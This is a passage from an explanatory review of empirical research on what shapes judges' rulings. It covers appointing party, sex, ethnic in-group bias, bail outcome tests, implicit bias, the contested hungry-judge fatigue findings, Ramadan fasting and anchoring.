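Harry Edwards and Patricia Wald, both former chief judges of the D.C. Circuit, argued that such studies exaggerate the role of politics. Appeals judges of both parties usually agree, and Edwards took this as evidence that the law settles most cases. Both judges also complained that researchers used small samples and left out unpublished decisions, which tend to be routine.

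Cohen answered with about 670,000 decisions from 1985 to 2020, published and unpublished. In most of them one party seemed weaker than the other, such as a prisoner suing prison officials. The table shows how often the weaker party won at least something:

| Type of case | Three Republican appointees | One Democratic appointee | Two Democratic appointees | Three Democratic appointees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
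| Criminal appeals | 11% | 12% | 14% | 16% |
| Prisoners against officials | 14% | 14% | 14% | 17% |
| Immigrants against the government | 10% | 11% | 15% | 20% |
| Individuals against institutions | 25% | 27% | 29% | 33% |
| All cases with a weaker party | 15% | 16% | 17% | 20% |

About 97% of the decisions were unanimous, but Cohen found that even among these, the weaker party won more often when the panel had more Democratic appointees. Unanimity therefore doesn't show that the law dictated the result, because three other judges might have unanimously decided the other way.

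Politics also mattered outside the contested subjects that Sunstein and his co-authors had studied. Cohen controlled for the type of case, the court and other factors, and found that replacing an all-Republican panel with an all-Democratic one raised the weaker party's success rate by 47% in civil cases on those subjects and by 44% in other civil cases.

Edwards and Wald were still right about most appeals. The weaker party won 15% of the time before one kind of panel and 20% before the other, so the two could disagree in at most 35% of cases, even if they never favoured the same weaker party. In at least 65%, the weaker party would lose before both. Among appeals heard by all-Republican or all-Democratic panels, the panel's party accounts for only about 0.4% of the variation in results, or 2% in immigration cases. These figures can be compared with the 11% for Thomas and Ginsburg, and are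 so low partly because most appeals fail whoever hears them. Immigrants were still twice as likely to win before an all-Democratic panel as before an all-Republican one.

Another objection is that the appointing president's party is a crude measure of a judge's politics. Cohen replies that a crude measure should make the effect look smaller than it is, since misclassified judges blur the difference between the two groups. That is a good answer to the claim that the effect isn't real. But Republican and Democratic appointees may also differ in their careers or personalities, so the measure may reflect more than politics.

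### Swiss judges with known parties

Swiss judges allow a more direct test because parliament elects the judges of the Federal Administrative Court, and most of them have a publicly known party. Hangartner, Lauderdale and Spirig (2025), in *Inferring Individual Preferences from Group Decisions*, studied 1,739 asylum appeals that the court received in 2007. A computer program assigned each appeal to three judges, mainly by language and workload.

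The court does not reveal how individual judges vote, so Hangartner and colleagues inferred each judge's leniency from the panels' decisions. If panels containing a certain judge grant more appeals, whoever the other members are, that judge is probably more lenient. They used this pattern to estimate the share of comparable appeals each judge would grant if deciding alone. The average was 4.8% for judges of the right-wing Swiss People's Party and 20.3% for Social Democrats. Individual judges ranged from 4.6% to 34.7%, so party left much of the variation between judges unexplained.

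Hangartner and colleagues also tested several accounts of how the three judges reach a decision. In the one that fit best, the chair's preference decided about 45% of cases (plausible range 17% to 77%) and the majority's preference decided the rest. The chair writes the first draft, and the other two judges must do extra work to oppose it. If judges simply voted according to their attitudes, it would not matter who chaired the panel. At least 8.4% of the appeals would have ended differently before another panel, a substantial share for a court that granted only 19.4% of them.

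### Trial judges

Trial judges have less freedom than appeals judges, since higher courts can reverse them. Harris and Sen cite research by Christopher Zorn and Jennifer Bowie that found that ideology has more influence in the appeals courts and the Supreme Court than in trial courts. But Epstein, Landes and Posner found that even in trial courts, Democratic appointees reached more liberal decisions than Republican ones.

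Mahari and Lera (2024), in *Early Career Citations Capture Judicial Idiosyncrasies and Predict Judgments*, tried to predict who would win 112,312 civil cases in US trial courts. They trained a program on the judge's party, sex, experience, workload and past decisions, as well as the circuit and date of each case. Its predictions were right 56% to 65% of the time, depending on the type of case, compared with 50% for guessing. Party can explain only part of that modest improvement. In civil rights cases, the most useful information was how often plaintiffs had won before the same judge.

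Party matters more for some comparisons between defendants, such as those by race and sex. Cohen and Yang (2019), in *Judicial Politics and Sentencing Decisions*, analysed the sentences of more than 500,000 federal defendants who were randomly assigned to judges. The gap in sentence length between black and similar non-black defendants was 3.0 months wider under Republican appointees than under Democratic ones, a difference equal to 65% of the baseline gap. Republican appointees also favoured women over similar men by 2.0 months more than Democratic appointees did. Both differences grew when judges had more discretion.

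A difference of a few months is small compared with the gaps of many years between individual judges in the Second Circuit experiment, though that experiment took place before the sentencing guidelines.

### Policy preferences or theories of law

Two judges may disagree about gun control because one wants fewer guns, or because they read the Constitution differently. Presidents can select judges for both their policies and their legal views, so a difference between the parties' appointees could come from either. Harris and Sen think it questionable to call such differences bias, because the law rarely provides one objectively correct answer. "Rarely" seems too strong for the ordinary appeals in Cohen's data, but their point holds for hard cases.

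Judges' policy preferences are easier to tell apart from their legal theories when the two would lead to different votes. A judge who believes courts should review agencies strictly ought to be as strict with liberal decisions as with conservative ones. In *Depoliticizing Administrative Law* (2009), Sunstein and Thomas Miles describe panels of Democratic appointees as especially likely to strike down conservative decisions by George W. Bush's administration. This pattern looks more like a policy preference than a general theory of review.

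Revesz's study of environmental cases provides similar evidence. Judges voted more ideologically when the Supreme Court was less likely to review the decision, as with challenges to an agency's procedures. A judge's honest view of the law shouldn't depend on how likely the decision is to be reviewed. The pattern could instead arise because the law on agency procedure is vaguer and leaves more room for honest disagreement.

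Other results fit a difference in legal philosophy better. Cohen examined about 80,000 civil cases between two individuals or two institutions, where neither side seemed weaker. Panels with more Democratic appointees were more likely to overturn the trial court's decision. A policy preference would not obviously favour whichever side appealed. Cohen suggests that Democratic appointees care more about correcting every error, while Republican appointees care more about saving the courts' time.

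Cohen and Dehejia's *Judges Judging Judges* (2024, revised 2026) is the newest large study of whether appeal judges also favour trial judges from their own side. It matched more than 400,000 appeals to the trial judges who had decided the cases. Panels reversed about 18% of decisions overall. Replacing an all-Republican panel with an all-Democratic one raised the reversal rate for Republican-appointed trial judges by 6.3 percentage points. After 2000, panels made up entirely of one party's appointees also reversed the other party's trial judges about one percentage point more often than their own side's. Epstein, Landes and Posner had earlier found no such effect in about 4,500 appeals, probably too few to detect a difference that small.

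Judges appointed before 2000 showed the same favouritism after that date, so new appointments cannot fully explain it. The favouritism was strongest in cases on contested subjects such as abortion. Cohen and Dehejia think this points to judicial philosophy more than party loyalty, since a loyal partisan would presumably protect allies in less contested cases too. But contested cases involve policy preferences as well as legal philosophy, so the finding does little to show which of those two influences the judges.

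In criminal cases, some judges may be harsher than others because they weigh two kinds of error differently. According to *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and AI, a strict judge jails more people who would not have reoffended, while a lenient judge releases more who will. If the law leaves that balance to the judge, either choice can be lawful. The review adds that ideology can also distort how judges assess evidence and precedents. A greater fear of crime might explain why one judge gives everyone longer sentences, but it less easily explains why the sentencing gap between similar black and non-black defendants was wider under Republican appointees.

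## How race, sex and group membership affect decisions

Judges may treat similar defendants differently because of their race, as the sentencing gap between black and non-black defendants suggests. Researchers also ask whether judges of different sexes or ethnic groups decide differently, and whether judges favour parties from their own group (in-group bias). These questions can have different answers. Suppose judges from group A release 70% of group A defendants and 60% of group B defendants, while judges from group B release 60% of group A defendants and 50% of group B defendants. Group A judges are more lenient, and both groups of judges release group A defendants more often. But there is no sign of in-group bias, because the gap between defendants is ten points whichever group the judge belongs to. Whether that gap is unfair depends on whether the two groups of defendants are otherwise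 similar.

### Female and male judges

*Untangling the Causal Effects of Sex on Judging* (Boyd, Epstein and Martin, 2010) counted more than 30 earlier statistical studies of whether women judge differently from men. It reported that about a third found clear differences, a third mixed results and a third none. One difficulty was that women on the US appeals courts were more liberal on average than the men. There were few conservative women to observe, so researchers using the usual statistical models had to guess how such women would vote.

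Boyd and her co-authors instead matched each woman's vote with the vote of a man in a similar case who resembled her in ideology, experience and other respects. They discarded votes without a good match, which left 590 of 1,245 votes in sex discrimination cases.

"Untangling the Causal Effects of Sex on Judging" compared the votes of male and female judges in 13 areas of law and found a consistent difference only in cases about sex discrimination at work. In those cases, women were about 10 percentage points more likely than similar men to vote for the person alleging discrimination. Men who sat with at least one woman were 12 to 14 points more likely to do so than similar men on all-male panels. There was no such difference between men and women in cases about abortion, affirmative action or sexual harassment.

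This pattern counts against the theory that women have a distinct approach to justice, because that theory predicts differences in most areas of law. It also fits poorly with the idea that female judges act as representatives of women, since they would then probably vote differently from men on abortion too. Boyd and colleagues prefer the explanation that women know from their own careers how discrimination at work happens, and that male colleagues find this knowledge credible. But the men may simply have wanted to stay on good terms with a colleague. Testing that properly would require panels of two women and one man, which were too rare.

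Chance seems unlikely to explain the difference between women and men, because the difference appeared in the area where the knowledge theory predicted it, and men's votes shifted in the same area. Chance is still possible, since 13 independent tests at the usual 5% level would produce at least one false positive about half the time even if sex made no difference anywhere. The evidence about colleagues is stronger because it held up in every analysis, while the difference between women and men was statistically significant only after the votes were matched.

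Boyd and her co-authors also argue that only the finding about colleagues can show cause and effect. A court could put a woman on a panel or leave her off, but nobody can change a judge's sex and keep the rest of her life the same. Her sex may have influenced her ideology and career.

### Judges with daughters

Chief Justice William Rehnquist usually defended the states against federal power, but he ruled that they had to obey the federal law on family and medical leave. Some journalists wondered whether watching his divorced daughter juggle work and children had influenced him. The effect of relationships on rulings is hard to test because people tend to choose friends who already agree with them. The effect of having a daughter is easier to test because parents do not normally choose the sex of a child.

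*Identifying Judicial Empathy* (Glynn and Sen, 2014) used this fact to study the votes of 224 federal appeals judges in 990 women's rights cases, most of them about discrimination at work. It compared judges who had the same number of children, because judges with large families are more likely to have a daughter and may differ in other ways. Judges with at least one daughter voted wholly or partly for the woman's side about 7 percentage points more often than judges with only sons.

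A second or third daughter made no clear further difference. Daughters also made no detectable difference in a sample of about 3,000 cases on all subjects, or in criminal cases alone. Glynn and Sen think it more likely that judges learned from their daughters about problems young women face than that daughters lobbied their fathers to become more liberal or that judges became more protective. Lobbying should have had a larger effect with each additional daughter and appeared in other cases, and more protective judges should have become tougher on men accused of rape. The effect was clearest among men, who presumably had more to learn, but the sample included too few mothers to show whether they differed.

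An objection is that liberal and conservative couples may follow different rules about when to stop having children. If conservatives were content with sons while liberals kept trying for a daughter, having a daughter would be a sign of a judge's views rather than a cause of them. There is some hint of this in the data, where 32% of Republican appointees with two children had no daughters, compared with 15% of Democratic appointees with two children.

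Glynn and Sen therefore looked separately at judges with one child, for whom the problem should be smaller. The difference was 16 points, but there were only 21 such judges, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 30. They also point out that if daughters were just a sign of liberal views, judges with daughters should have voted more liberally in other cases too. This is a reasonable answer, but the effect still needs testing in other periods. The method came from the economist Ebonya Washington's 2008 study of the US Congress, and researchers who later extended that study found the effect only in the years she had covered.

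### In-group bias in Israel

Researchers test for in-group bias by checking whether the gap in outcomes between two groups of parties depends on which group the judge belongs to. *Let My People Go* (Gazal-Ayal and Sulitzeanu-Kenan, 2010) applied this test to first bail hearings in Israel, where a judge decides whether a suspect stays in custody. At weekends, cases went to Arab or Jewish judges at random. If Arab suspects faced stronger evidence than Jewish suspects, this would therefore widen the gap equally before both groups of judges, and could not be mistaken for in-group bias.

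The judges favoured suspects from their own ethnic group when deciding whether to detain them, but Gazal-Ayal and Sulitzeanu-Kenan found no ethnic bias in the length of detention. The comparison can't show whether Arab judges were too lenient with Arab suspects, Jewish judges were too harsh with them, or both.

*Judicial Ingroup Bias in the Shadow of Terrorism* (Shayo and Zussman, 2011) found in-group bias in Israeli small claims courts too. It examined rulings from 2000 to 2004, a period of severe violence, in cases that were assigned to Arab and Jewish judges effectively at random. The bias was stronger where there had been more terrorism near the court in the previous year, which suggests that the conflict made judges more conscious of ethnicity, even in ordinary disputes about money. But *Conflict and the Persistence of Ethnic Bias* (Shayo and Zussman, 2017) found no general decline in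 the bias from 2007 to 2010, although the violence had fallen.

### Five million cases in India

The largest study of in-group bias, *In-Group Bias in the Indian Judiciary* (Ash, Asher and colleagues, 2023), found almost none. The researchers collected more than five million criminal cases from India's trial courts. The records did not state anyone's sex or religion, so they trained a program to infer both from names, with over 97% accuracy. Caste is harder to infer, so they used a shared surname as a rough substitute for shared caste.

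Indian courts assign cases by rules unrelated to the defendant's identity, so Ash and colleagues could compare defendants of the same sex or religion who faced the same charge in the same court and month, but came before different judges. Sharing the judge's sex, religion or surname made no difference overall to the chance of acquittal or the speed of the decision. The results ruled out an average effect larger than 0.6 percentage points, whereas similar studies elsewhere had usually reported effects of 5 to 20 points.

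The contrast may arise because group identity matters more in some courts than in others. The researchers looked for bias in situations that might make Indian judges more conscious of identity. In the 2023 version, defendants who shared the judge's religion did about two points better during Ramadan, but the estimate was only marginally significant. The later journal article reports no bias by sex or religion, even where identity may be especially prominent. The clearest exception was that judges favoured defendants who shared a rare surname with them. A rare surname may mark a much closer group than religion does, but few defendants share one with their judge.

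Another reason may be that studies with striking results are more likely to be published. In a small study, an estimate has to be large to stand out from chance. If researchers or journals drop the studies that find nothing, the remaining ones will exaggerate the typical effect. Ash and his co-authors applied a statistical test to earlier studies with similar designs and found signs that null results were missing. The largest earlier study, which covered about 250,000 cases in Texas, was also the only one they found with similarly weak effects. Race is a prominent issue in American courts, so the Texas result fits selective publication better than it fits the theory about identity.

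Selective publication probably explains part of the contrast, but it doesn't show that the Israeli findings are wrong. Judges may really favour their own group in some courts and not in others, and in some they may be harsher on it. *Judges, Juveniles, and Ingroup Bias* (Depew, Eren and Mocan) found that in one US state's juvenile courts, Black juveniles were more likely to be locked up if their judge was Black, and white juveniles if their judge was white.

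A national average near zero can also hide large differences between judges, because those who favour their own religion can offset those who are harder on it. Yoresh and Zou (2026), in *The lifecycle of judicial bias*, estimated how much each Indian judge favoured defendants of the same religion. Within the same court, moving such a defendant from a judge at the 25th percentile of bias to one at the 75th raised the chance of acquittal by 7.5 percentage points, or 45% of the average acquittal rate. But each judge's estimate is based on far fewer cases than the national average, so chance can make judges look more different than they are.

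Experience seems to matter as well. Judges exposed to Hindu-Muslim riots in their first five years of service later acquitted 17.5% more defendants of their own religion. Yoresh and Zou found no such change in judges who worked alongside colleagues of other religions during those years. Working with biased colleagues reduced acquittals of defendants from other religions by 3.2 percentage points.

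None of these comparisons can detect a bias that all judges share. Ash and his co-authors point out that Muslim and non-Muslim judges could both be unfair to Muslims. The police may also arrest or charge one group more readily before any judge is involved.

### Why average reoffending misleads

To detect a bias that judges share, researchers need a standard for how the parties ought to be treated. Bail provides one, because judges are supposed to consider whether a defendant is likely to commit another offence or miss court if released. *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Yang, 2018) found that Black defendants in Miami and Philadelphia were 3.6 percentage points more likely than white defendants to be given monetary bail, which makes release depend on money. This gap alone does not prove bias, because the two groups may have differed in risk.

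Comparing defendants with the same charges and criminal records may not isolate bias, because the judge may have seen something relevant that the data leave out, such as how a defendant behaved in court. Controlling for criminal records can also hide unfairness. If the police search Black people more often, a Black defendant may have a longer record than a white defendant who behaved the same way.

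Another approach, called an outcome test, is to look at what happens after release. If judges set a stricter standard for Black defendants, the Black defendants they release should be safer than the white ones. However, comparing the average reoffending rates of all the Black and white defendants released can give the wrong answer.

Suppose a judge releases every defendant whose risk of reoffending is below 30%. In group A, half of the released defendants have a risk of 10% and half have a risk of 25%, for an average of 17.5%. In group B, half have a risk of 20% and half have a risk of 25%, for an average of 22.5%. The judge applied the same threshold to both groups, but group A's lower average makes it look as if she was stricter with them. The averages differ only because group A has more defendants far below the threshold.

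The test can even get the direction of the bias wrong. Suppose the judge becomes stricter with group B and releases its members only if their risk is below 22%. She now detains the B defendants with a 25% risk, so the average risk among the B defendants she releases is 20%. This is higher than group A's 17.5%, so the test still suggests bias against group A, even though she is now biased against group B.

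### Finding the defendants at the margin

The outcome test works better if it compares only marginal defendants, the riskiest people a judge is still willing to release. If judges apply the same threshold to both races, marginal defendants of both races should reoffend at the same rate. But court records do not show who was marginal.

Arnold, Dobbie and Yang solved this by comparing stricter and more lenient judges who received similar cases, more or less at random. The extra people whom the lenient judge releases are the marginal ones. In this invented example, each judge sees 100 white and 100 Black defendants:

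| Defendants | Stricter judge | More lenient judge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 60 released, 9 reoffend | 70 released, 12 reoffend | 10 more released, 3 more reoffend (30%) |
| Black | 50 released, 8 reoffend | 60 released, 10 reoffend | 10 more released, 2 more reoffend (20%) |

On average, about 17% of the defendants the lenient judge releases reoffend, for both races. But 30% of marginal white defendants reoffend, compared with 20% of marginal Black defendants, so a Black defendant has to be safer to get released.

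Arnold, Dobbie and Yang found this pattern in Miami and Philadelphia. They concluded that bail judges were biased against Black defendants, and that inexperienced and part-time judges were substantially more biased than others. In the 2017 version of their paper, they add that both Black and white judges were biased, which a test for in-group bias could easily miss. They think the judges probably relied on stereotypes that exaggerate how dangerous Black defendants are. This would explain why experienced judges were less biased, although they may differ from new judges in other ways.

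The simple version of the method assumes that a lenient judge would release everyone a strict judge would, plus some others. Real judges do not always agree about which cases are strongest, as the Canadian refugee appeals showed. If the lenient judge in the example detained some people whom the strict one released, the ten extra releases would be the number released only by the lenient judge minus the number released only by the strict one, and the reoffending rate calculated for them would be harder to interpret. Arrests may also be an unreliable measure of reoffending. If the police are quicker to arrest Black people, the test will overstate how often marginal Black defendants reoffend and so understate the bias against them.

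### Equal risk, unequal release

A judge can pass the outcome test and still treat people of equal risk differently. Two defendants might each have a 20% risk of reoffending, and the judge might release anyone whose risk she estimates at below 30%. She can't observe the true risk, so she combines what she knows about each defendant with the average for their race. She estimates 25% for the white defendant and 32% for the Black one, so she releases only the white one. She has applied the same threshold to both, and the averages she used may be accurate. Economists call this statistical discrimination. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020) points out that outcome tests miss it, and so can't rule out every violation of US anti-discrimination law.

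They therefore asked instead whether white and Black defendants in New York City who would behave the same way if released had the same chance of release. Nobody knows how the detained defendants would have behaved. But if a judge released everyone, the reoffending rate among her defendants would equal the average risk of all defendants. No judge does this, but some come close. Since judges receive similar cases, researchers can use the reoffending rates of defendants released by the most lenient judges to estimate the average risk for each race.

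Suppose this gives an average risk of 20% for white defendants and 30% for Black defendants. If judges release 76 of 100 white defendants and 12 reoffend, they have released 12 of the 20 who would reoffend if released (60%) and 64 of the 80 who would not (80%). If they release 64 of 100 Black defendants and 15 reoffend, they have released 15 of the 30 who would reoffend (50%) and 49 of the 70 who would not (70%). The overall gap in release rates is 12 points. Between defendants who would behave alike, the gap is 10 points, and the difference in risk accounts for only the other two.

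Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022) found that about two-thirds of the gap in release rates came from unequal treatment of this kind. In the 2020 version, differences in risk explained less than a third of the gap. The researchers found evidence of both racial bias and statistical discrimination.

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull explain that their measure counts both direct discrimination and indirect discrimination through characteristics that seem neutral, so these figures do not show that two-thirds of the gap came from judges considering a defendant's race. Suppose judges detain people who have no steady job, and fewer Black defendants have one. If having a job is a weak predictor of risk, Black defendants will be detained more often than equally risky white ones, even by a judge who never knows their race. Such a judge might be impartial in the root sense of *White*, since she applies the same rule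 to everyone, but the defendants would still have good reason to object to the rule.

### Implicit bias

If judges rely on racial stereotypes, they may not realise it. Psychologists try to measure such associations with the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort faces and words as fast as they can by pressing one of two keys. In one round, Black faces share a key with unpleasant words and white faces share one with pleasant words, and in another round the pairing is reversed. Someone who is faster in the first round is said to have an implicit preference for white people. Most white Americans show this preference, as Rachlinski, Johnson and colleagues (2009) note in *Does Unconscious Racial Bias Affect Trial Judges?*

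Rachlinski and colleagues gave a test of implicit bias to a large sample of American trial judges and asked them to decide hypothetical cases. The judges had the same kinds of implicit bias as other people, and these biases could influence their decisions, but the judges could compensate if they were motivated enough. It is unclear how often judges make that effort on a busy day in court, because the cases in the study were hypothetical and the judges knew that researchers were studying them.

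Psychologists disagree about how well the test predicts behaviour. In 2009 Anthony Greenwald, who introduced the test, and his colleagues combined earlier studies and found an average correlation of about 0.24 between scores on race tests and behaviour, which would account for roughly 6% of the differences in people's behaviour. In 2013 Frederick Oswald and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.15, which would account for roughly 2%. Defenders reply that even a small effect matters when it is repeated over thousands of decisions. That may be true of a whole court system, but it does not make the test a good guide to any one judge, especially as people often get quite different scores when they retake it.

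A court that wants to know whether it treats Black defendants unfairly would therefore learn more from its own decisions than from its judges' scores on implicit bias tests. *Implicit Bias in Judicial Decision Making* (Wistrich and Rachlinski, 2017) lists auditing, testing and training among the ways to combat implicit bias. But an audit that compared only raw release rates or average reoffending could easily lead the court to blame the wrong judges.

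## Fatigue, anchoring and other irrelevant influences

A judge's energy and mood vary more from day to day than her politics and background. If energy and mood affect her rulings, she may decide the same case differently before and after lunch, which is an example of occasion noise. Researchers have also tested whether irrelevant numbers influence judges and whether judges can ignore inadmissible evidence.

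### The hungry judge study

The most famous evidence comes from *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011), which analysed 1,112 rulings that eight Israeli judges made on 50 days. Most of the cases were requests for parole, which is release before the end of a prison sentence. In the rest, prisoners asked for smaller changes, such as the removal of a tracking device. A judge heard between 14 and 35 cases a day, at about six minutes each. Breaks for a late-morning snack and lunch divided the day into three sessions.

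The judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of each session. The rate fell to nearly zero by the end and returned to about 65% after the break. All eight judges were more likely to grant a request at the beginning of a session than at the end. The severity of the prisoner's crime made no clear difference.

Danziger and colleagues suggested that repeated decisions tire judges, who then choose the easier option of leaving the prisoner where he is. Refusals did seem to take less effort, since they took 5.21 minutes on average, compared with 7.37 for favourable rulings, and the written decisions were about half as long. Nearly half of the refusals only postponed the matter. The judges ate in every break, so the researchers could not tell whether food, rest or a better mood explained the recovery afterwards.

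Of 16 parole board members surveyed, 15 thought the order of cases made no difference, and the other thought later prisoners did better. They may have missed the pattern partly because the fall to nearly zero depends on a few unusually long sessions. In the first 80% of each session, the rate of favourable rulings fell by about 45 percentage points.

### Was the order random?

The study shows an effect of fatigue only if prisoners heard late in a session had cases as strong as those heard early. Danziger and colleagues argued that they did, because the order depended mainly on when the prisoners' lawyers arrived, and the lawyers did not know when the judge would take a break. Offence severity, time served and previous imprisonments also differed little between early and late cases.

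Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard challenged this in a letter published the same year. *Beware the Lure of Narratives* (Chatziathanasiou, 2022) describes their findings in a critique of writers who use the hungry judge story to argue for AI in courts. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard interviewed people who worked on the parole hearings and learned that boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break. Among the cases from each prison, those of prisoners without lawyers usually came last. In the data Weinshall-Margel and Shapard collected, these prisoners won 15% of the time, compared with 35% for prisoners with lawyers. The two researchers also suspected that lawyers with several clients presented their strongest cases first.

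Danziger and colleagues replied that the order of cases still predicted the rulings after they controlled for legal representation. But they did not report the size of the remaining effect, and they had data on which prisons the prisoners came from for only five of the 50 days. Still, lawyers alone could not explain the original result. Even if every prisoner at the start of a session had a lawyer and nobody at the end did, success rates of 35% with a lawyer and 15% without would produce a fall of 20 points, not the 65 originally reported.

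### How a decline can appear without fatigue

Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, used a computer simulation to show that the success rate could fall during a session even if the judge never tired. The simulated judge decides every case correctly, and the cases arrive in random order. She works for up to an hour at a time and postpones any case that would take her past the hour until after the break.

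In the simulation, as in the real data, 36% of cases end favourably, and these take longer on average. Suppose the judge has five minutes left. Only 12% of the favourable cases are short enough to fit, compared with 46% of the unfavourable ones. Out of 1,000 cases:

| Type of case | Number | Share that fits in five minutes | Cases the judge could start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 360 | 12% | 43 |
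| Unfavourable | 640 | 46% | 294 |
| Total | 1,000 | 34% | 337 |

Only 43 of the 337 cases that the judge could still start, or about 13%, would end favourably. After the break, she starts with the longer cases she put off, so the success rate jumps. The simulated rate began at about 45% and fell towards zero.

The size of this effect depends on how much case lengths vary. The version that gives these figures used a standard deviation of two minutes, but in the real data it was about five. Glöckner also tried a wider, more realistic spread and reported a similar decline. With those settings, however, the same calculation gives about 28% instead of 13%, not far below the overall rate of 36%.

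Time management can also explain the decline only if the judge has some idea of how long the next case will take. Danziger and colleagues said that judges learned the details only when the prisoner appeared, though the thickness of a file might be enough of a clue. When the simulated judges had no foresight, the decline disappeared. It returned, at about 15 points, when Glöckner let each ruling slightly resemble the one before and left out the last 5% of cases in each session, as Danziger and colleagues had done in their graph. He estimated that time management could explain a fall of 15 to 45 points. It could not easily explain why judges were so generous first thing in the morning, when there were probably few postponed cases waiting.

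Another objection is that the original effect is too large to be psychological. Glöckner calculated that a fall from 65% to 5% is equivalent to almost two standard deviations. The psychologist Daniel Lakens compared this to the height difference between young Dutch men and women. If hunger affected people that much, he wrote, society "would fall into minor chaos every day at 11:45". When 23 laboratories tested mental depletion on 2,142 people, they found almost no effect. A morning of parole decisions may be more tiring than a laboratory task, but it would have to be vastly more so to explain the original figures.

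### Newer parole data from Israel

Two of the original researchers have since studied the same parole system with new data. *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism* (Meier, Levav and colleagues, 2025) analysed 804 parole rulings from 2005, 2006 and 2008. The approval rate fell from about 60% to about 30% within a session. After controls for the judge, the prisoner's record and other factors, each later place in the queue reduced the chance of parole by 1.4 percentage points.

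Prisoners heard later in a session were again less likely to have a lawyer, but this seems to explain little of the decline in parole rates. The first three prisoners in a session were 17 percentage points more likely to have a lawyer than later prisoners, and those with a lawyer were 18 points more likely to get parole. The difference in lawyers would therefore give the early prisoners an advantage of only about three points (0.17 × 0.18). Parole rates also fell during a session both among prisoners with lawyers and among those without.

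Meier and colleagues also tested Glöckner's explanation. If judges postponed long cases until after a break, cases early in a session should take longer than later ones. They found no clear difference, although their estimate was too imprecise to rule out a gap of two or three minutes between cases ten places apart. In a better test, they left out the last five minutes of each session, when a judge would be most likely to avoid long cases, and the decline remained about as steep.

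These results make it more likely that the order of cases had some effect, though a smaller one than the 2011 study reported. But riskier prisoners may have tended to come later, in which case the judges were right to refuse more of them. Prisoners heard later were more likely to return to prison after their release, by about one percentage point for each place in the queue. Meier and colleagues conclude that longer imprisonment made them more likely to reoffend, but a difference in risk would produce the same pattern. Although the recorded characteristics give little sign of such a difference, the judges heard things at the hearings that aren't in the data. The new study is also not an independent replication, since it shares a setting and two authors with the 2011 study.

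### Bail hearings before and after meals

In an independent test, *Pretrial release judgments and decision fatigue*, Shroff and Vamvourellis (2022) examined 96,318 hearings in a large American city at which 41 judges decided whether to release defendants before trial without conditions. The court had fixed meal breaks and the judges generally knew nothing about the next case, so they had little opportunity to put off long cases.

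The release rate fell by almost 20 percentage points between 9 and 11 in the morning, but this drop is not a reliable measure of the judges' fatigue, because defendants who appeared at different times faced different charges and had different records. After Shroff and Vamvourellis adjusted for these differences, the release rate fell by about six points between 10 a.m. and 1 p.m., and by another six between 6 p.m. and 9:15 p.m. It did not fall in the sessions after lunch and after dinner.

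Lunch made no detectable difference to the release rate. The rate was 0.5 percentage points higher in the half hour after lunch than in the half hour before, and the true difference was probably between a fall of two points and a rise of three. Cases just before and after lunch were very similar, so the comparison is a good test of whether a meal makes judges more generous. The result easily rules out a rise as large as the one in Israel, at least in this court.

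Shroff and Vamvourellis also considered that a tired judge might save effort by agreeing with the prosecutor rather than by refusing bail. In 39,157 cases with a recorded request from the prosecutor, the rate of agreement hardly changed during a session. Fatigue could still explain the small declines before lunch and dinner, but the theory doesn't obviously explain why judges would tire in the morning and not in the afternoon. Meier and colleagues mention another study in which asylum judges were actually less likely to grant asylum in the earlier cases of the day.

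### Fasting during Ramadan

*Ramadan fasting increases leniency in judges from Pakistan and India* (Mehmood, Seror and Chen, 2023) found that judges became more lenient during Ramadan, when observant Muslims do not eat or drink between dawn and sunset. This is the opposite of what we would expect if hunger made judges harsh. The study covered about half a million cases and 10,000 judges over half a century. Besides comparing Ramadan with the rest of the year, the researchers could compare short fasts with long ones, because Ramadan moves through the seasons and day length varies with latitude.

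According to The Vibes' *Judges fasting for Ramadan are more lenient*, Muslim judges acquitted around 40% more often during Ramadan and were 10% more likely to acquit for each additional hour of fasting. Other judges showed no such increase. Courts assigned cases to judges at random, so weaker prosecutions during Ramadan are unlikely to explain the difference between the two groups.

Avner Seror, one of the study's authors, linked the judges' leniency to the idea of clemency in the ritual, according to *Judges fasting for Ramadan are more lenient* (2023). Longer fasts may make that idea more prominent as well as making judges hungrier, so the study does not show that hunger itself makes people merciful. Judges in Pakistan told Seror's co-author Sultan Mehmood that they were "too lenient" during Ramadan.

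Mehmood and colleagues also found that higher courts heard fewer appeals against these judges' Ramadan rulings and reversed fewer of them. Seror thought fasting seemed to help the judges decide correctly. But convicted defendants may have more reason to appeal than prosecutors do, so a rise in acquittals could reduce appeals even if the rulings were no better.

### Anchoring

When people have to choose a number, they tend to pick one closer to a number they have just seen, even if it is irrelevant. Psychologists call this anchoring. It matters in court because judges must often turn a description of harm or guilt into a sum of money or a length of time.

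Rachlinski and Wistrich describe several experiments in which researchers gave judges the same case with different numbers. In one, which they ran with Chris Guthrie, a plaintiff mentioned a television show in which someone with a similar claim had won $415,300. Judges who read this detail awarded her eight times as much as judges who did not. In another, judges fined a nightclub named after its street address three times as much when it was called Club 11,866 as when it was called Club 58.

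Unlike the television award, which might have given the judges a rough idea of what such claims are worth, a roll of the dice gives no information. Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack had a few dozen German legal professionals roll dice before sentencing a shoplifter in an invented case. The researchers had loaded the dice to show a total of either 3 or 9. Those who rolled 3 gave sentences of about five months on average, and those who rolled 9 gave about eight. The small sample makes the exact difference uncertain, but the nightclub experiment found an effect in the same direction with an equally meaningless number.

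All of these cases were hypothetical, like those in the Second Circuit study of sentencing. Anchoring is harder to detect in real cases because the numbers judges see are usually informative. For example, judges' bail decisions closely follow prosecutors' recommendations, but judges and prosecutors may be responding to the same facts. Shawn Bushway and his co-authors avoided this problem by studying sentencing recommendations based on mistaken information. These recommendations influenced sentences as much as accurate ones did. This is stronger evidence of anchoring than a correlation alone, because the true facts of the case did not support the recommended number.

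The unit of time judges use can affect how long a sentence they give. In an experiment by Rachlinski and his colleagues, judges told to sentence in months gave sentences about 40% shorter than those told to use years. Rachlinski and Wistrich compare this with Finland, where sentences fell by 25% after judges switched from months to days, though the country made other reforms at the same time.

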